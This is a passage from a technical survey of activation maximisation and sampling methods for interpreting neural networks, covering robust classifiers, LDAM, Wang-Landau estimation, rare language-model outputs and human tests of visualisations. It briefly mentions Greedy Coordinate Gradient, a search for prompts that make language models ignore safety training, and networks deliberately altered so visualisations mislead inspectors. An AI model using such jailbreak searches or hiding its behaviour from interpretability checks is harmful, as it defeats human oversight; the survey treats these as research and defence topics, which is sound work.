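Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, tested whether robust classifiers trained without adversarial examples still produce static. They used randomised smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image. Their 50-layer ImageNet network had seen Gaussian noise in training but no adversarial examples. They followed the gradient of the average logit, estimated from 20 noisy copies at each step.

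Gradient ascent on an ordinary network only seemed to add noise, while ascent on the smoothed network gave the images clear features of the target class. Researchers call gradients that do this perceptually aligned. The pictures often lacked overall coherence, and one "solar dish" consisted of several overlapping dishes. Stronger smoothing tended to give a single object, and weaker smoothing scattered its features across the image. Adding adversarial training to the smoothed network made no large difference. The evidence is visual, with no numerical scores.

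Smoothing can improve gradients without fitting any density, because it removes fine ripples from the logit. Averaging sin(mx) over Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to x multiplies it by exp(−m²σ²/2). For m = 10 and σ = 0.5, the noise level in most of the experiments, the ripple shrinks by a factor of about 270,000, while a slow wave with m = 1 loses only 12% of its amplitude.

This fits the explanation by Srinivas and colleagues that robust training removes a model's sensitivity to changes that lead away from the surface of plausible photographs. They illustrate it with a linear model w·x trained with weight decay, whose weights end up as a weighted sum of the training images. A change perpendicular to all the training images therefore has no effect on the output. The gradient is w, so it looks like the data even though the model has learned no density.

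Their explanation also accounts better for why the gradients get worse again when robust training goes too far, as happened on both CIFAR-10 and 64 × 64 ImageNet images. By then the network is losing sensitivity along the surface too. Flatness of the energy can't be the full explanation, because a completely flat energy has no gradient for ascent to follow.

JEM's image quality is harder to explain by robustness alone. Grathwohl and colleagues reported that JEM resisted attacks considerably better than an ordinary network. But when Zhu and colleagues tested the published model with a standard attack that changes each pixel by at most 8 grey levels out of 255, its accuracy fell from 92.9% to 6.11%. JEAT's accuracy fell from 85.16% to 30.55% under the same attack, yet its images scored only slightly better than JEM's. A much less robust model can therefore produce images of similar quality,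 at least when training includes a sampler that starts from noise and exposes the network to unrealistic images directly.

Fitting a density can nevertheless make a model more robust. *Implicit Generation and Generalization in Energy-Based Models* (2019), an earlier version of Du and Mordatch's paper, reports a class-conditional model that withstood changes of more than 13 grey levels better than an adversarially trained network. The model was trained without adversarial examples, and its accuracy on clean images was only 49.6%. When Grathwohl's group repeated the test with a stronger attack, the model had an advantage only above 18 grey levels.

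Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, tested the link between robustness and recognisable gradients in the other direction. They trained classifiers directly to have perceptually aligned gradients and found that the classifiers became significantly more robust, and that better alignment brought more robustness. This makes it less likely that the images are a peculiarity of one training procedure. The result doesn't favour the energy account over the one based on the surface of photographs, since both connect good gradients with resistance to small changes.

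The better gradients help even when a separate model supplies the image prior. *Diffusion Models Beat GANs on Image Synthesis* used an ordinary classifier for guidance. *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance* (2022) replaced it with an adversarially robust one, trained for the different noise levels of the diffusion process. With the same class and random seed, the robust classifier led to better images. Since a diffusion model supplied the prior in both cases, the improvement came from the class gradient.

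## Using the correspondence to interpret networks

Someone interpreting a network usually has to explain it as it is, without retraining it to give better images. Activation maximisation shows which image excites a unit most. Sampling can also show the different kinds of image that excite the unit, and how much of the input space leads to a given output.

### A sampler for inspecting units

Jiang and colleagues built their sampler, Langevin Dynamics Activation Maximization (LDAM), for engineers who want to see what a unit responds to, even while the network is still training. Its target density is

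p(x) ∝ exp([f(x) − ½λ₁‖x‖² + λ₂·D(x)] / T)

Here f(x) is the unit's activation and D(x) is the output of a discriminator, which learns to tell real images from those the sampler generates. The engineer watches the samples as a live animation and can change the weights and the noise at any time.

The discriminator trains during the session. The sampler runs until D(x) exceeds 0.9, and the discriminator then trains on half a batch of these images and half a batch of real ones. This adapts the prior to the artefacts the sampler is currently producing. But each update also changes the target density, so images from different points in a session come from different distributions.

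The strength of this prior is also hard to judge from the formula. If D(x) lies between 0 and 1 and λ₂ = T = 1, the discriminator can favour one image over another by a factor of at most 2.7. Che and colleagues use the discriminator's logit, which has no such limit. In practice, the discriminator's influence also depends on how the sampler rescales its gradient.

A heavily weighted discriminator tends to keep the sampler producing one kind of image. To reach another kind, the user lowers the weight or raises the temperature, which makes the images noisy, and then restores the settings so that the noise gives way to a new kind of image. This is a good way to discover kinds of image that excite a unit, but it can't show how common each kind is, because how often each one appears depends on how the user changes the settings.

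### The LDAM case studies

Jiang and colleagues sampled images for each of the ten logits of LeNet-5, a small classifier of handwritten digits. Without a prior, the samples looked like static. When they added the L2 penalty and averaged many samples, light strokes appeared where brightness raises a digit's logit and dark strokes where it lowers it, while pixels with no effect averaged to grey.

They then used these averages to study parameter averaging, which means averaging a network's weights from several points late in training. The ordinary network was 98.7% accurate after ten passes through the data. Averaging its weights over the last five passes raised this to 99.11%, and averaging the predictions of the separate networks gave 99.09%. For the digit 4, the ordinary network's image had one dark vertical stripe in the centre, while the weight-averaged network's image had many. Jiang and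 colleagues saw a similar effect on CIFAR-10, particularly for birds, cats and dogs. They concluded that weight averaging makes a network respond to a wider variety of images.

The pictures don't establish this, because each one is an average of samples. Ten samples with one stripe each, all in different places, have the same average as ten identical samples, each with ten fainter stripes. Only the first case involves several modes, and telling the two apart requires looking at the individual samples. Averaging the weights may also change the size of the logits, which would alter the balance between the unit, the penalty and the noise even with the same settings.

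On CIFAR-10 the researchers also compared LDAM's images with those from plain activation maximisation using the same L2 penalty, and judged LDAM's clearly better. Much of the improvement could come from averaging, since LDAM's images were again averages. Adding the discriminator made ships and trucks easier to recognise but reduced the variety that the researchers had attributed to weight averaging.

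They trained an AlexNet and a ResNet on ImageNet. When they increased the discriminator's weight for the Shih-Tzu class, the pictures changed from local shapes and textures to larger structures. With the same settings for both networks, the ResNet's responses to the aeroplane class covered smaller parts of the image than AlexNet's.

Jiang and colleagues generated one set of digits with the classifier switched off, leaving only the discriminator. Such images are useful as a control. If a feature is as common in them as in images made for a unit, finding it in the unit's images is not evidence about the unit.

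### Faces, dogs and houses

Nguyen and colleagues applied their sampler to unit 196 in the fifth convolutional layer of AlexNet, which earlier work had identified as a face detector. Each unit in this layer applies the same filter at every position in the image. At any one position, a softmax over all the layer's units gives unit 196's share. They ran 10 chains of 200 steps each and kept only the images for which this share was at least 0.97. They then picked 400 of these at random and displayed them with similar images side by side.

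The display contained human faces from different angles, with and without hats, as well as dog faces and masks. It also contained things that barely resembled a face, such as houses with windows like eye sockets, and what looked like green hair above a flesh-coloured patch. A single maximising image could hardly have shown all of this. The same procedure for unit 243, which earlier work had identified as a text detector, also produced more varied images than previous methods.

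The houses are the most informative result, because they suggest a mistake to look for in real photographs. The frequency of each kind of image is much less informative. The researchers used the "noiseless" version of their sampler, which doesn't sample from a known density. All 2,000 images came from 10 chains, and successive images in a chain tend to be similar, so the 400 pictures may amount to far fewer independent draws. The cut-off at 0.97 also removes images that excite the unit only moderately.

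An unexpected image is best treated as a hypothesis to test on real inputs. The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes two cases in which researchers did this:

- They searched for images that would make a captioning network output "A bird is sitting on a branch", and got branches without birds. They then erased the bird from a real photograph, and the network still reported one.
- Images made for a network that recognises activities in videos looked like sets of unrelated frames. When the researchers shuffled the frames of real videos, the network's top predictions stayed similar.

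Both cases relied on noise-free search. A researcher can notice that none of the maximising images for a bird caption contains a bird without having the full distribution. The survey also shows that such a search can reveal a programming error. A network trained on images with their colour channels in the wrong order produced maximising images in the same wrong colours, although its accuracy might not have revealed the error.

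### Images that a classifier wrongly accepts

A classifier can be very confident about an image that belongs to none of its classes. Zhao, Cao and Lin (2021), in *Revealing the Distributional Vulnerability of Discriminators by Implicit Generators*, use the classifier itself to generate such images and then train it to be less confident about them. They look for images whose class probabilities have low entropy:

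H(x) = −Σ_y p(y | x)·log p(y | x)

The entropy is near zero when one class has almost all the probability, and largest when all classes are equally likely. Through a series of bounds, the researchers replace it with an energy that is easier to sample from:

E(x) = Σ_y u_y·(1 − exp(u_y)), with u_y = f_y(x)/5

This energy is a poor substitute for the entropy. Suppose a two-class classifier gives one image the logits (10, 10) and another the logits (5, −5). The classifier is completely undecided about the first image and assigns the second to class 1 with a probability of 0.99995, yet the density exp(−E(x)) is about 12 billion times higher for the first. Adding the same amount to every logit changes this energy but not the entropy. One of the bounds also assumes that the log-sum-exp of the logits is at least their sum, which is false for the first image, where the log-sum-exp is 10.7 and the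 sum is 20.

The sampler departs from the density too. It adds the correct amount of noise for its step size, but it keeps only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so a steep slope and a gentle one have the same effect. It also limits pixels to the range from −1 to 1. If a pixel's gradient never changes sign, the favoured end is only about 7 times as probable as the other for small steps, however steep the energy is.

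Still, the method works in practice. The classifier was almost certain about the generated images at first. Zhao and colleagues then fine-tuned it to assign equal probability to every class for these images, generating new ones as it changed. Its confidence in them fell towards 0.1, the lowest possible value with ten classes. The table shows how well the confidence of an 18-layer ResNet separates familiar images from unfamiliar photographs. Each figure is the probability that a familiar image gets higher confidence than an unfamiliar one, averaged over eight sets of unfamiliar photographs.

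| Familiar images | No fine-tuning | Fine-tuning on Gaussian noise | Fine-tuning on generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 92.1% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 91.2% | 91.7% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.6% | 82.1% | 89.3% |

Plain noise achieves most of the improvement for house numbers but almost none for the other two, so for those the generated images must contain something more specific than noise. The generated images are also specific to the network. Detection was generally worse when Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned one architecture on images generated from another. Images from a frozen copy of the same network also helped less, because fine-tuning removes some weaknesses and creates others.

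### How many inputs give each output

A set of samples shows which images excite a unit, but not how rare those images are. *Gradient-based Wang-Landau Algorithm* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) estimates this directly by estimating g(z), the share of all possible images with whole-number pixel values for which the classifier's logit is z. Physicists call the corresponding quantity, with energy in place of the logit, the density of states.

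Random images can't provide this estimate, because nearly all of them are static with similar logits. The Wang–Landau algorithm deliberately steers away from outputs it has already visited. It divides the range of logits into bins and keeps a running estimate S of the logarithm of g in each bin:

1. Start with S = 0 in every bin.
2. Use the gradient to propose a pixel change that is likely to lead to a bin with a lower S.
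3. Accept the change with probability min(1, exp(S_old − S_new)·q(x | x') / q(x' | x)), where the q terms correct for the bias of the proposals, as in MALA.
4. Increase S in the bin where the image now is.
5. When the sampler has visited all bins about equally often, halve the increment and continue.

Each visit to a bin makes the sampler less likely to return to it, so the sampler eventually leaves even a very common output and reaches the rare ones. Liu and colleagues added the gradient in step 2. The original algorithm proposes random changes, which almost never turn static into a digit. On a problem small enough to check every input, their estimate matched the exact answer.

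Once g is known, we can calculate what a correct Langevin sampler would produce at any temperature. With a uniform reference distribution, the logits of samples from exp(f(x)/T) are distributed as

p(z) = g(z)·exp(z/T) / Z(T), with Z(T) = Σ_z g(z)·exp(z/T)

This also gives the partition function, which Langevin sampling leaves unknown. Suppose nearly all images have a logit of −10 and one in 10¹⁰⁰ has a logit of 30. At T = 1, each of the rare images has about 2 × 10¹⁷ times the density of a common one, but they are so rare that the sampler would practically never show one. They make up most of the samples only below a temperature of about 0.17. A sampler's images can therefore change completely with the temperature, even if it converges at every temperature.

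Liu and colleagues applied the method to two networks that distinguish the digits 0 and 1. Both gave very negative logits to the vast majority of possible images, which people can't recognise as anything, so they confidently classified images that contain no digit. Even among images with the same logits as real digits, unrecognisable ones were far more numerous. This is expected because real digits occupy a tiny share of the space of possible images, and it means that a logit in the range typical of real digits is weak evidence that an image is a digit.

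They also noticed that the darkness of the background changed in a regular way as the logit rose, and suspect that the networks use it as a shortcut. One could test this by changing the background of real digits. The method is limited because the sampler may miss some kinds of image within a bin even if it visits all the bins equally often.

### Rare outputs of language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) estimates how often a language model outputs a particular token (a word or part of a word) when its inputs are drawn from a known distribution p(x), such as random sequences of English words. It focuses on behaviour that is too rare to observe in ordinary testing but could become common if the inputs change, especially if someone chooses them maliciously.

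They studied transformers with one, two and four layers on eight input distributions, in which every token is independent of the others. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs from each distribution. They chose target tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵ and allowed each method only 65,536 runs of the model. A set of 65,536 random runs would detect a token of probability 10⁻⁷ in only about one attempt in 150.

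Importance sampling draws inputs from a different distribution q(x), in which the target token t is more common, and corrects for the change:

Probability of t = average over q of [p(x)/q(x)]·1(x produces t)

The last factor is 1 if the model outputs t and 0 otherwise. If a token with probability 10⁻⁷ appears in 10% of the samples from q, for example, the ratio p(x)/q(x) in those samples must average 10⁻⁶. For one of their methods, Wu and Hilton choose

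q(x) ∝ p(x)·exp(f_t(x)/T)

where f_t is the logit of the target token. This is the density given earlier for hidden units, with text in place of images. Here the choice of T is much less troublesome, because the correction cancels its effect on the answer. T affects only how many samples one needs.

The correction contains the unknown normalising constant of q. We can estimate it from the same samples, because the average of exp(−f_t(x)/T) over q is one divided by that constant. But inputs with low logits contribute most to this average, and q rarely produces them, so the estimate can be unreliable when T is small.

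### Sampling in discrete text

An ordinary Langevin step can't be applied to text, because there is nothing halfway between two tokens. Wu and Hilton use the gradient to choose replacements instead:

1. Pick a random position in the text.
2. Represent the token there as a list with one entry per token in the vocabulary, 1 for the current token and 0 for all others, and compute the gradient of the target logit with respect to this list. Each entry of the gradient estimates, up to a constant, how the logit would change if that token took the position.
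3. Draw a replacement at random, with a probability that rises exponentially with this estimate.
4. Accept or reject it using the Metropolis–Hastings test.

A single gradient estimates the effect of substituting each of the 48,262 tokens in the vocabulary, whereas testing every substitution would take 48,262 runs. But the estimates are linear and replacing a token is a large jump, so they can be inaccurate. A sampler for text can't reduce this error by taking smaller steps, as one for images can, so the accept–reject test matters much more for text.

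Wu and Hilton took the idea for the proposals from Greedy Coordinate Gradient, an algorithm that searches for prompts that make a language model ignore its safety training. Their random walk is the sampling counterpart of that algorithm, which maximises an objective. They also tried a simpler method that adjusts the token probabilities at each position separately. It can fail when the logit depends on a combination of tokens, for instance when it is high only if the last two tokens are identical.

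Both methods need to find examples of the rare output, and if they find none, the estimate is likely to be zero. Wu and Hilton therefore tested an alternative that needs no examples. It splits the model's final internal activation for each input into two uncorrelated parts, a and b, combines every a with every b, and counts how many of the resulting artificial activations would produce the target token. With 65,536 real inputs, there are about 4.3 billion artificial activations.

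The loss for each estimate is r − ln r − 1, where r is the true probability divided by the estimated one. This loss is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, so it penalises underestimates more. Importance sampling did better than the methods that extrapolate from ordinary activations, and both did better than random testing.

The extrapolation assumes that a and b are independent, but the split only makes them uncorrelated. For example, if a is a standard normal variable and b = a² − 1, they are uncorrelated even though a determines b. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which studies the same problem in the same range of probabilities, identifies the independence assumption as a source of bias when the activations are not Gaussian.

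### Images for neurons in the visual cortex

Experiments on living brains inspired activation maximisation, and neuroscientists have since applied it to them. Researchers can't get a gradient from a living neuron, so they can either search without one or train a network to predict the neuron's responses and use the gradient of its prediction.

The survey by Nguyen and colleagues describes two teams that used image generators to make pictures to activate neurons in living macaques. One team's pictures resembled monkeys and the nurses the animal often met. The other team's pictures, made for neurons already known to respond to faces, showed eyes. Both teams used generators trained on ImageNet, which contains many monkeys, so some details of the pictures may come from the prior.

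Pierzchlewicz, Willeke and colleagues (2023), in *Energy Guided Diffusion for Generating Neurally Exciting Images*, studied neurons in V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system. They trained a network to predict the neurons' responses and added the gradient of the predicted response to the score of a diffusion model, as classifier guidance does with a classifier's gradient. Plain gradient ascent can produce images that excite the predicting network only because of quirks the neuron doesn't share. To check for this, the researchers tested the images on a network with a different architecture that predicts the same neurons' responses. The diffusion images transferred better to this network than those from gradient ascent, and generating them took 4.7 times less computing time.

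This is reasonable evidence that the prior removes some of the quirks of a single network. But two networks trained on the same recordings can make the same mistakes, and only showing the images to the animal would reveal those.

### Tests with people

Testing whether these images help someone predict what a unit will do is better than judging how natural or meaningful they look, as researchers often do. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2021) showed participants reference images for a unit and asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. Some participants saw synthetic images from a popular activation maximisation method, and others saw photographs that strongly excite the unit.

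| Reference images | Synthetic | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Several | 82 ± 4% correct | 92 ± 2% correct |
| One | 65 ± 5% correct | 73 ± 4% correct |

Guessing would give 50%, so the synthetic images helped, but photographs helped more. Participants who saw photographs were also faster and more confident. The task favours photographs to some extent, because the new images were photographs too and participants could look for similar objects.

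Defenders of synthetic images also claim that these images isolate the feature that causes a unit's response. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* They asked people which of two square patches of a photograph, when covered, would change the unit's activation more. People were right 60 ± 3% of the time without reference images, 68 ± 4% with synthetic images, and 66 to 67% with alternatives such as photographs that strongly activate the unit. Synthetic images had no clear advantage over the alternatives, even in the task that should suit them best.

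Both studies tested images from noise-free search, so they don't show how well people would do with samples from a density that includes a good image prior. Zhou and colleagues' raters saw samples of this kind but did not have to predict anything. Borowski's task would be suitable for testing them, with strongly exciting photographs as the baseline.

### Networks altered to mislead

In *Don't Trust Your Eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) built networks with deliberately misleading visualisations. They added circuits that make activation maximisation produce an arbitrary picture but hardly affect how the network processes ordinary photographs. Checking such a network's accuracy would therefore not reveal the manipulation.

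Geirhos and colleagues also found that networks nobody has tampered with process synthetic images very differently from photographs, so the images may be poor evidence about normal behaviour in these networks too. They proved that visualisation can be reliable only for a very small set of functions, which doesn't include neural networks in general. Anyone who relies on it therefore needs additional assumptions about the network.

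The sampling view suggests using a prior p(x) as a partial defence against such a circuit, which creates a peak in the activation far from ordinary photographs. The peak then has a higher density than a photograph only if its extra activation, divided by T, exceeds its deficit in log p(x). A good prior makes that deficit large, but someone who controls the circuit can raise the activation further. Zhou and colleagues' cap on the activation would limit this. A simpler check is to compare the generated image with the photographs that excite the unit most, because the circuit leaves the responses to photographs almost unchanged.

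### What to report with the images

Since the same unit can yield very different images, a reader needs to know how the researchers made them. The table compares the information given for two of the experiments above.

| | Jiang and colleagues, aeroplane class | Nguyen and colleagues, unit 196 |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Logit | Unit's softmax share at one position (stated for the selection) |
| Prior | L2 penalty with weight 0.1, discriminator with weight 0.75 | Image generator, and autoencoder with weight 10⁻⁵ |
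| Step size | Left to the user | 1 |
| Noise | Left to the user | 10⁻¹⁷ |
| Starting points | Gaussian noise | Not stated for this unit |
| Chains | Not stated | 10 chains of 200 steps |
| Selection | Average over 200 frames | Share of at least 0.97, then 400 at random |

A description of the objective should specify whether the search used a logit, a log-probability or a hidden activation, and for a hidden unit, whether the value was taken before or after the ReLU. The prior includes everything else that favours some images over others, such as jitter, blurring, a generator or a limit on the activation. Images made with the prior alone, under the same settings, would let readers judge which features come from the unit.

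The report should give both the step size and the noise level, because their ratio sets the temperature. It should also give any settings for momentum or gradient rescaling.

Starting points matter most when the chains don't mix, because they then determine which peaks the search finds. The report should also give the number of separate chains, the length of each, and the rule for choosing which images to show. Four hundred images from 400 independent chains would be much better evidence of variety than 400 from 10. If several chains from very different starting points produce the same mixture of images, that is some evidence that the mixture reflects the density. We can learn little about the unit from the proportions if each chain stays with its own kind of image.
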